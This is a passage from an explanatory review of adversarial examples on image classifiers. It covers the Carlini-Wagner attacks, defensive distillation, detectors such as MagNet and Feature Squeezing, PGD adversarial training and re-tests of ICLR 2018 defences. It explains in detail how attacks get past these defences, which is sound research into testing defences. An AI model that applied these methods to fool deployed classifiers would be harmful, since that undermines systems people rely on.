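f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Suppose the logits are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, and the target is dog. Then f is 1, and it falls to 0 when the dog logit equals the cat logit. If κ is 0, f can fall no further, and the optimiser only reduces the size of the change. If κ is 5, f continues to fall until the dog logit is 5 higher than every other logit. A higher κ therefore produces an adversarial example that the network misclassifies with more confidence, but it usually requires a larger change. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measured distances.

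Pixels have to stay between 0 and 1, and the simplest way to ensure this is to clip them after every step. Clipping can upset optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps, such as Adam, the one Carlini and Wagner used. They also tried clipping inside the function f. That can leave a pixel stranded far outside the range, where small changes to it have no effect and its gradient is zero. Their preferred solution was to replace each pixel by a new variable w:

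x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, always lies between −1 and 1, so the optimiser can adjust w freely and the pixel stays in range. In the tests, the method of keeping pixels in range made less difference than the choice of f. With the gap in logits as f and random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after every step and 4.11 with clipping inside f.

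The constant c still has to be found for each image. The linear classifier in the DeepFool example shows what it does. There the image was in class 1, class 3 trailed by 2, and every unit of movement towards class 3 closed the gap by 3. With class 3 as the target, the attack has to choose the distance d that minimises

d² + c · max(2 − 3d, 0)

If c is 0.2, the minimum is at d = 0.3, short of the boundary at 0.667, so the label does not change. As c grows, the minimum moves outwards until it reaches the boundary at c = 0.444, and it stays there for any larger c. On a real network a large c does harm, because the first steps go wherever f falls fastest and the optimiser may settle on an adversarial example further away than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes.

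Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works. They lower c after a success, raise it after a failure and narrow the range each time. To compare the seven functions, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a change within 5% of the best for any c, and in 98% of cases the change was within 30% of the best.

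The attack also runs gradient descent from several random points near the original image, because a single run can get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. It then rounds the result, since an image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The changes are so small that rounding sometimes undoes their effect, and the attack then adjusts single pixels until the image fools the network again. This adjustment never failed in the tests. All the success rates that Carlini and Wagner report are for rounded images.

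### The L0 and L-infinity versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack, then estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying the change in that pixel by the gradient of f there. It restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value, keeps it fixed from then on, and repeats until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them. With random targets on MNIST, the new attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it would have had to compare about 2³⁶ pairs of values at every step. Carlini and Wagner's was the first published L0 attack to reach chosen target classes on ImageNet.

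L-infinity is hard to minimise for a different reason, which is that its gradient involves only the pixel with the largest change. An optimiser reduces that change while another grows, then switches to the other and makes little progress. Carlini and Wagner replaced the distance term with a penalty on every pixel that has changed by more than a limit τ. The limit starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time the attack brings all the changes below it. The attack improved only slightly on earlier ones. With random targets, the average largest change was 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10. For an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, which takes many small steps instead of one, the averages were 0.19 and 0.014. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the older method was slightly better, at 0.0078 against 0.0092.

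### Comparison with DeepFool

DeepFool is untargeted, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their L2 attack's result for the easiest wrong class. On MNIST, the average change was 1.36 for their attack and 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.17 and 0.85, and on an ImageNet network 0.32 and 0.91. They estimated that their attack was 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier attacks but took no more than a few minutes per image.

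Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool for this test, and an independent comparison produced partly different results. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) ran both attacks on networks with the same design, using Carlini and Wagner's own code at its default settings and DeepFool from a public library. Converted to ordinary L2 distances, the median changes on MNIST were about 1.3 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1.8 for DeepFool, close to the original figures. On CIFAR-10 they were about 0.15 and 0.13, slightly favouring DeepFool, which also found smaller changes on all three ImageNet networks in the study.

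The Carlini-Wagner result on CIFAR-10 is similar in both papers, while DeepFool's differs by a factor of about six. Part of the gap may come from comparing a mean with a median, since a few bad failures can raise a mean a lot. But the Carlini-Wagner attack's fivefold advantage on CIFAR-10 probably comes more from how Carlini and Wagner implemented or ran DeepFool than from the method. For one ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues counted about 7 forward and 37 backward passes per image for DeepFool and 16,000 of each for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The case for the slower attack is clearest where DeepFool fails entirely, as it did on distilled networks.

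### How much distillation was worth

Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at temperature 100 and attacked them with all three methods. Every attack succeeded on every image, even when aimed at the hardest target class. The table gives the average size of the change to the image for random targets.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
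|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". This is a fair verdict on the original claim, since Papernot and colleagues had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, and the new attacks always did. The changes to the images were also still tiny. An L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than 3 steps out of 255.

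That claim is too strong as a description of the distances. With distillation, the L2 distance rose by 25% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, it more than doubled, from 0.17 to 0.36. Carlini and Wagner wrote that the L-infinity attack did about equally well on distilled and undistilled networks, but on CIFAR-10 it needed a change more than 75% larger to fool the distilled network.

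These increases might only mean that a distilled network is harder to search. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack provides a check because it uses only the predicted label, so vanishing gradients cannot affect it. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave it misclassified. Its median L2 distance from the original was about 8% larger for the distilled network on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues also concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness, but the distilled CIFAR-10 network was somewhat harder to fool with two very different attacks.

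The temperature may have had little to do with it. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example (the correlation was −0.05). When they ran JSMA on the same networks, its success rate dropped as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. They describe this experiment only for MNIST, so it doesn't explain the larger increase on CIFAR-10. That increase was also measured by comparing individual networks, and two networks trained the same way can differ by chance.

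### Simpler attacks that also work

The Carlini-Wagner attack got much of its reputation from beating defensive distillation, but a much simpler attack would have been enough. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (Katzir and Elovici, 2019) followed up an earlier finding that the targeted version of the fast gradient sign method gets past the defence. Katzir and Elovici trained a distilled network on two MNIST digits at temperature 30. The untargeted method failed on most images and the targeted one succeeded, even though both have the same goal when there are only two classes.

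Their explanation is based on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The gradient with respect to each logit is the network's probability for that class minus the label, which is 1 for the class used in the loss and 0 for the rest. An untargeted attack uses the correct class. A distilled network gives that class a probability of 1, so the gradient is 1 − 1 = 0 for the correct class and 0 − 0 = 0 for every other class. A targeted attack uses a wrong class, the target, so the gradient has the largest possible magnitude for two logits: 0 − 1 = −1 for the target and 1 − 0 = 1 for the correct class.

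This seems to contradict Carlini and Wagner, who found that L-BFGS failed on distilled networks although it is targeted and uses cross-entropy. The difference probably comes from the software. A program that computes the softmax first and then its logarithm ends up taking the logarithm of zero and loses the gradient, whereas combining the two operations in one formula gives a gradient of −1. Carlini and Wagner also noted that distillation still resisted the fast gradient sign method when the attacker divided the logits by the temperature, which should have restored the gradient. They could not explain this, and a vanishing gradient does not explain it either.

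Katzir and Elovici drew the wider conclusion that blocking targeted attacks would mean removing the gradients a network needs to learn. This does not follow from their calculation. A strong gradient gives an attacker a direction, but a network's robustness depends on the distance to the boundary, which may still be large in that direction.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, the defence's inventors Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade it, and attributed this to gradient masking and to adversarial examples made on other networks. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs, and tested it against the two older attacks and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. In preliminary tests on MNIST, the new version detected or correctly classified many adversarial examples with small changes, but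 some settings of the Carlini-Wagner attack still evaded it.

### The transfer test and the proposed benchmark

Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so an attacker can build them on another network without using the defended network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner therefore argued that any real defence must prevent this transfer.

An adversarial example that only just crosses the first network's boundary may fall on the correct side of the second's. Raising κ pushes it further across, so Carlini and Wagner used κ to make the test harder to pass. They began with two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at a κ of about 20. When they distilled the second network at temperature 100, transfer still reached 100%, but only at a κ of 40. The attack had again broken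 distillation, and it used no gradients from the defended network.

Raising κ also enlarges the change to the image. At a high enough κ, the altered image may no longer resemble the original, so testing a defence with it reveals little about robustness to slight changes. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the distance between the original and altered images.

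After the first break, in July, Carlini and Wagner asked designers to find out why an attack fails on their defence and to look for an argument that nobody could adapt the attack to work. The second paper turned this advice into two tests for any proposed defence. The first is to run a powerful attack, such as one of theirs, directly on the defended network. Of their three attacks, they recommended L2, because they expected a defence that stopped it to stop the other two as well. The second test is to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and show that they do not transfer to the defended one. Carlini and Wagner hoped later researchers would use the attacks as a benchmark, and put the code for all three online.

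## Attack suites become routine, and ten detectors fail, 2017

Carlini and Wagner had asked designers to run a powerful attack directly on the defended network. Over the next year, many designers ran a powerful attack on the undefended network instead, fed the finished images to the defence, and reported the results in a table with one row per attack. They usually tested the fast gradient sign method, JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks. A fixed list of published attacks like this is called an attack suite. In *APE-GAN*, for example, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) reported that their defence resisted five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

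### The attack libraries

Two free software libraries made these tables easy to produce. CleverHans appeared in 2016 and by 2018 offered 11 attacks, including DeepFool and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) argues that researchers needed shared code because, without it, high accuracy under attack could mean either a robust model or a badly programmed attack. This concern was reasonable, since DeepFool's results on CIFAR-10 varied so much between implementations.

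The same report tells users of CleverHans that high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, likewise told researchers that benchmarking with the library would make them sure of robustness to the best known attacks. Neither claim holds, because standard code removes only one cause of misleadingly good results, programming errors. It does not help if the defence leaves the attack without a usable gradient, as distillation did, or if the tester attacks the wrong network. The CleverHans report's sample sentence for publishing results gives the library version, the attack, its ε and the resulting accuracy, but not whether the attacker computed gradients on the defended model.

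*Foolbox* (2017) introduced a second library, which worked with most popular programming frameworks. The library measured robustness by the smallest change to an input that fools the model.

### MagNet's results

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) built a defence from auto-encoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. An auto-encoder trained only on ordinary images should copy those well and adversarial examples badly, so MagNet rejects an image if the copy differs too much from it. On CIFAR-10 it also compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and the copy. If the image passes, MagNet gives the classifier the copy instead of the original, which is meant to remove any small adversarial change.

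The table shows Meng and Chen's results. Where they tried two budgets, the smaller comes first.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 96.8%, 91.1% | 100%, 100% | 46.0%, 40.5% | 99.9%, 100% |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 95.2%, 72.0% | 100%, 100% | 28.6%, 11.1% | 96.0%, 99.9% |
| Iterative, L2 | 86.7%, 76.6% | 99.2%, 100% | 18.4%, 6.6% | 76.3%, 83.3% |
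| DeepFool, L-infinity | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

In these figures, MagNet succeeds on an adversarial example if it rejects the image or classifies it correctly, so it can score 100% on adversarial CIFAR-10 images but only 86.8% on ordinary ones.

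Several of the attacks were very weak. On MNIST, Meng and Chen ran the fast gradient sign method with ε at 0.005 and 0.01. Earlier researchers had used 0.25 or 0.3. A change of 0.005 is little more than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. In the first three rows of the table, the undefended MNIST classifier still got at least 72% of the images right, so MagNet had little to defend against.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks were much stronger, but Meng and Chen aimed them at the undefended classifier too. Their attacker knew everything about the classifier but none of MagNet's parameters. When the budget of the L2 iterative attack doubled on CIFAR-10, MagNet's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 83.3%. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The measured accuracy rose because larger changes are easier to detect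 and the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

Meng and Chen reported that when they aimed the Carlini-Wagner attack at the part of MagNet that replaces images, every adversarial example fooled it. They doubted that any defence could withstand an attacker who knew its parameters, and proposed keeping the parameters secret, as cryptographers do with keys. The defender would train several auto-encoders and pick one at random for each image. In what they called the gray-box threat model, the attacker knows how MagNet works and how the defender trained it, but not the resulting weights.

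Meng and Chen tested this idea with eight auto-encoders on CIFAR-10, leaving out the detectors. The attacker tried to fool only one auto-encoder at a time. The resulting adversarial examples almost always succeeded if MagNet picked that auto-encoder, and failed more than 90% of the time if it picked another. Accuracy with random choice was about 81%, roughly what one would expect if seven of the eight choices were safe. Meng and Chen also conceded that their good results might mean only that existing attacks were not powerful enough.

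### Feature Squeezing's results

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed a simpler detector. It simplifies an image, for instance by rounding the colours to fewer levels or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. It then scores the image by adding up the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities for the original and the simplified version. If the probabilities for cat and dog go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 1.4. When the detector uses several kinds of simplification, it takes the highest score. On CIFAR-10 it rejected images that scored above 1.14.

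Xu and colleagues tested eleven attacks, counting each targeted attack once for each of two choices of target. They used CleverHans code for the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version and JSMA, and the inventors' own code for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks. They altered 100 images with each attack and used half of them in the final measurement, so each rate below is based on about 50 examples. Where there are two figures, the first is for attacks targeting the next class in the list, and the second is for attacks targeting the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

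| Attack | Caught, MNIST | Caught, CIFAR-10 | Caught, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
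| All attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

The detector also rejected 4% of ordinary images on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues stated that their attacker did not know about the defence.

On the colour images, the detector caught nearly all the Carlini-Wagner examples but missed most of those from the fast gradient sign method, the oldest and crudest attack tested. Xu and colleagues suspected that their method works best on small changes, such as those the Carlini-Wagner attacks make. They had made a similar point in an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), in which a median filter alone cut the success rate of targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks from nearly 100% to below 6%.

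The size of the changes cannot be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed almost half of the iterative attack's images, even though their changes averaged 0.37 in L2, smaller than the 0.45 to 0.53 of the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack. The iterative attack keeps increasing the loss after the image has crossed the boundary, whereas a Carlini-Wagner attack stops at a set margin, so smoothing may undo the Carlini-Wagner changes more easily. Whatever the cause, the attack that makes the smallest changes on an undefended network is not necessarily the hardest for a defence to stop.

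### Three attackers and one detector

Detectors had become popular because nobody had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of them, from seven papers, and defined three attackers by what they know:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and makes adversarial examples for the undefended model. This is an oblivious attack.
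- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. This is an adaptive attack.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

A detector that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker also fails against attackers who know more. The limited-knowledge test is informative only if a detector stops the zero-knowledge attacker but not the perfect-knowledge one.

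One of the ten detectors, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, adds an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-class classifier. The defender trains an ordinary network, makes an adversarial example from each training image, labels these examples as the eleventh class and trains a new network on the original images and the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt this defence on MNIST, using their own L2 attack to make the training examples. They then made adversarial examples from new images by attacking the original, undefended network. The defended network classified 98.5% of these as adversarial and assigned the correct digit to half of the rest.

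Next they ran the same attack on the defended network, and it succeeded every time. The average distance from the original image was 2.26, 10% more than the 2.05 on the undefended network.

The attack needed no changes. Its objective compares the target's logit with the highest logit of any other class, and on the defended network the other classes include an eleventh, "adversarial". Making "7" the top class therefore also keeps the image out of the eleventh class. In the first experiment the optimiser could not take that class into account, because it worked on a network with only ten classes.

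Either experiment could appear in a results table as "Carlini-Wagner, L2", but one would show a defence that stops over 98% of attacks and the other a defence that stops none. Naming a strong attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester also says which model it targeted.

For the limited-knowledge attacker, Carlini and Wagner ran a transfer test like the one in their 2016 paper, but with two defended networks. Adversarial examples made on one fooled the other 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3. The same test with two undefended networks also gave 98%, at a distance of 5.1. Not having the weights forced the attacker to make larger changes, but the detector made those changes only slightly larger.

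### The other nine detectors

Other detectors are separate from the classifier, so an attacker has to combine the two. For one such detector, Carlini and Wagner built a function that outputs the classifier's ten logits and an eleventh for "adversarial", equal to (D + 1) times the highest of the ten. D is the detector's score, which is positive for images it rejects. If the highest logit is 2 and D is 0.5, the eleventh logit is 3, so the function labels the image adversarial. If D is −0.5, the eleventh logit is 1, so the function gives the same label as the classifier. Carlini and Wagner could then attack this function as if it were a single network.

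The table gives MNIST results for five of the ten detectors. The average distance on the undefended network was 2.05.

| Detector | Oblivious Carlini-Wagner examples stopped | Average distance, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh class | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 2.31 |
| Comparison with training images in the last hidden layer | most (no rate given) | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | 75% | 3.68 |
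| Blurring the image first | 80% | no increase |

Blurring was the easiest to defeat, because averaging each pixel with its neighbours is the same as adding one more layer to the network. Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that layer included.

The dropout detector was the hardest to defeat. It runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and rejects images on which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by combining it with the classifier as described above, but it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The detector measures disagreement using probabilities, which change too unevenly for the attack's constant c to work well, a problem they had also met in 2016. They then sampled several fixed versions of the network and looked for an image that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. A designer who had stopped after the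 first attempt would have reported that the detector mostly withstood an adaptive attack.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against the oblivious attack. One, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of examples from simpler attacks but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples, while rejecting 28% of ordinary images. All ten failed against adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner counted five that gave no extra robustness, three that gave a little and two that helped only on simple datasets. The dropout detector does not fit that last description well, since it raised the distance on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1. The changes were still invisible, but Carlini and Wagner called the dropout detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

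### The trouble with MNIST

Results on MNIST often did not carry over to CIFAR-10. The detector that compares images with the training set in the last hidden layer was among the best on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 80% of adversarial examples as more normal than the original images.

Another detector used principal component analysis, which expresses an image as a sum of patterns ranked by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial digits contained far more of the lowest-ranked patterns than ordinary digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the black border that MNIST's makers had left around each digit. The border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the attack had changed them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border.

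Carlini and Wagner therefore advised testing on more than MNIST. They also asked designers to report how many ordinary images a detector rejects and to publish their code. Seven of the ten detectors had no published code.

### MagNet and APE-GAN

MagNet claimed security only against an attacker who did not know its parameters, so an attack that used them would not have refuted the claim. In a second paper, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), Carlini and Wagner accepted this condition. They trained 32 auto-encoders and looked for images that fooled the classifier after passing through any one of them, and that none of the matching detectors rejected. To leave a safety margin, they set their detectors to reject 1% of ordinary images, stricter than MagNet's 0.1%. They then tested the images on a MagNet whose auto-encoders they had not used in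 the attack.

The attack reached its chosen target class 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average distance rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen had found that an image made for one auto-encoder rarely fools another. Keeping the choice of auto-encoder secret still gave little protection, because an image made to fool 32 of them usually fools a new one.

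APE-GAN also cleans images before classification, with a network that learned to undo the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the cleaning network and the classifier together, and it always succeeded. The average distance rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10. They found that cleaning the adversarial examples left them about a third farther from the original images.

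MagNet's results against oblivious attackers still stood, but Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) challenged them in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*. They used the elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels) to the Carlini-Wagner objective. At each step, it cancels changes below a threshold and shrinks the rest, so the changes concentrate on the pixels that matter most. Lu and colleagues made their examples on the undefended classifier, with no knowledge of MagNet. On MNIST, about 90% of them got past MagNet, compared with at most 10% for the Carlini-Wagner attack at any confidence setting. On CIFAR-10, the figures were about 80% and 52%.

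The MNIST result is more convincing than the CIFAR-10 result. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce MagNet's published performance, so they had to train their own version. On CIFAR-10, that version let through 52% of the Carlini-Wagner examples, while Meng and Chen had reported less than 20% at every confidence setting. The elastic-net changes on CIFAR-10 were also about six times larger in L2. Still, Meng and Chen had expected their results to extend to other attacks because MagNet was not trained on any, but on MNIST a small change to one attack in their suite let it get past MagNet.

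### The dispute over Feature Squeezing

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences could produce a strong one. Combining three of the ten detectors on CIFAR-10 raised the average distance needed to fool them all only from 0.11 to 0.18.

He and colleagues also attacked Feature Squeezing, which combines several ways of simplifying an image. One of these, rounding colours, leaves no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually does not alter its rounded value. They therefore left the rounding out when computing the gradient, checked each intermediate image against the full detector, and restarted from several random points. They fooled the detector on every image. The average distance from the original image rose from 0.21 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST. They called the MNIST distance very small,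 but Carlini and Wagner thought people could begin to notice changes at 3.81.

Xu and colleagues replied in the final version of their paper by running the attack on their latest MNIST detector, which had a much stricter threshold. The attack's success rate fell to 68% for untargeted attacks and to 44% and 24% for the two kinds of target. When they also limited the change to any pixel to 0.3, it was 1% or less. They were right to limit the size of the change, but they did so by clipping the changes made by an L2 attack. Clipping can undo an adversarial example even when a search within the limit would have found one. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) then reported that existing attacks with stronger settings could get past the combined detector with little visible change.

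Researchers went on testing defences with oblivious attacks. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, appeared at a leading security conference in 2019. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, objected that it tested every defence with adversarial examples made for undefended models. DEEPSEC also averaged each defence's results over all the attacks. A defence that always stops nine attacks and never stops the tenth would score 90%, although an attacker who knew this would use the tenth.

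## Gradient masking and the defences of ICLR 2018

MagNet, Feature Squeezing and the ten detectors were each built on an idea about what makes adversarial examples unusual, and attacks were then sought to test it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started from the claim they wanted to make, that no change within a fixed set fools the model, and turned it into a training objective. The attack they used in training, projected gradient descent (PGD), became the usual fixed-budget attack.

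### The min-max objective and PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change every image first, and look for weights that keep the loss small anyway:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, which in their experiments contains every change of at most ε to each pixel. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the defender's problem of making that highest loss as small as possible. If the loss on an image is small for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed on that image, including attacks not yet invented.

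Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The attack starts at a random point within the budget and takes steps of size α. After each step, Π moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step of size ε from the original image.

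On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 of the 255 brightness levels and trained against an attack that takes seven steps of 2 levels each. A pixel with the value 100 can then range from 92 to 108. If the attack starts it at 105 and the gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection Π cuts back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel's value, whereas the fast gradient sign method uses only the direction of the initial gradient.

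Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images to see how close it gets to the true maximum loss. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. They admitted that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. The evidence also comes from networks with ordinary gradients. If a defence ruins the gradients, all 100,000 runs can reach similar losses and still miss the true maximum.

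### Adversarial training

The training procedure follows from the objective. For each batch of training images, the program runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with the altered ones and takes an ordinary training step. Danskin's theorem justifies this procedure. If the attack has found the exact maximum, a training step that lowers the loss there also lowers the min-max objective. The theorem assumes an exact maximum and a smoother function than a typical network. Neither assumption holds here, but the loss still fell steadily during training.

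Training against PGD required large networks. Small ones sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label. The table shows the robust accuracy of the best networks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
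| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner function | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Adversarial training reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on ordinary images, which was 95.2% with normal training. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". They put the code online and invited other researchers to attack both networks.

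For the fifth row, Mądry and colleagues used PGD to optimise the Carlini-Wagner function, the gap in logits, inside the perturbation budget. This differs from the minimum-norm attack of 2016, so a row labelled "CW" in a later paper can mean either attack.

### Why robust accuracy became the headline figure

Earlier papers on the two attacks mostly reported the average size of the smallest change needed to alter the classification. Seven of the nine defences from early 2018 discussed below instead have an L-infinity limit on the size of the change, and the main figure reported is usually accuracy against attacks within that limit.

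One reason is that robust accuracy matches the training objective. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels may not withstand a change of 9, and the average distance mixes the two cases. Computing time probably mattered too, since PGD with seven steps is fast enough to run on every training batch, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needs a search over c for every image.

Minimum-norm attacks are also awkward to use with a budget. They stop just past the boundary, so a tester who allows a larger change gets the same image back. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) clipped the changes made by DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack to budgets of 2, 8 and 16 levels on CIFAR-10. At all three budgets, their defended network's accuracy was 80% against DeepFool and 78% against Carlini-Wagner. An iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, which keeps raising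 the loss for as long as the budget allows, reduced accuracy to 71%, 46% and 25% respectively.

### Masking that a network learns

Distillation masked a network's gradients by making them round to zero. Training can also teach a network gradient masking, so that its gradients mislead an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from a one-step attack. The network classified 92.3% of ordinary images correctly, but 95.2% of images altered by the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 16 levels, a sign that the attack was failing. Against the iterative version of that method, with a budget of only 4 levels, it classified 9.2% correctly.

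Na and colleagues found out why by comparing the gradient at the original image with the gradient a short distance along the attack's path. On a similar network, the two gradients soon pointed in different directions, and over part of the path in slightly opposite ones. Moving further along the first gradient could then lower the loss instead of raising it. Training had made the gradient misleading at the point where the one-step attack computes it.

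### The re-test of nine defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined gradient masking that comes from a defence's design, which they call obfuscated gradients. They re-tested the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested a newer set of defences.

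"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested each defence under the threat model stated in its own paper, so any successful attack would count against the original claim. The attacker knows the weights and the defence. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows how it draws them but not the values it will draw. The ImageNet attacks were targeted, because mistaking one breed of dog for another has little bearing on security.

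| Defence | What it does | Dataset | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects unusual distances to other images | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
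| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
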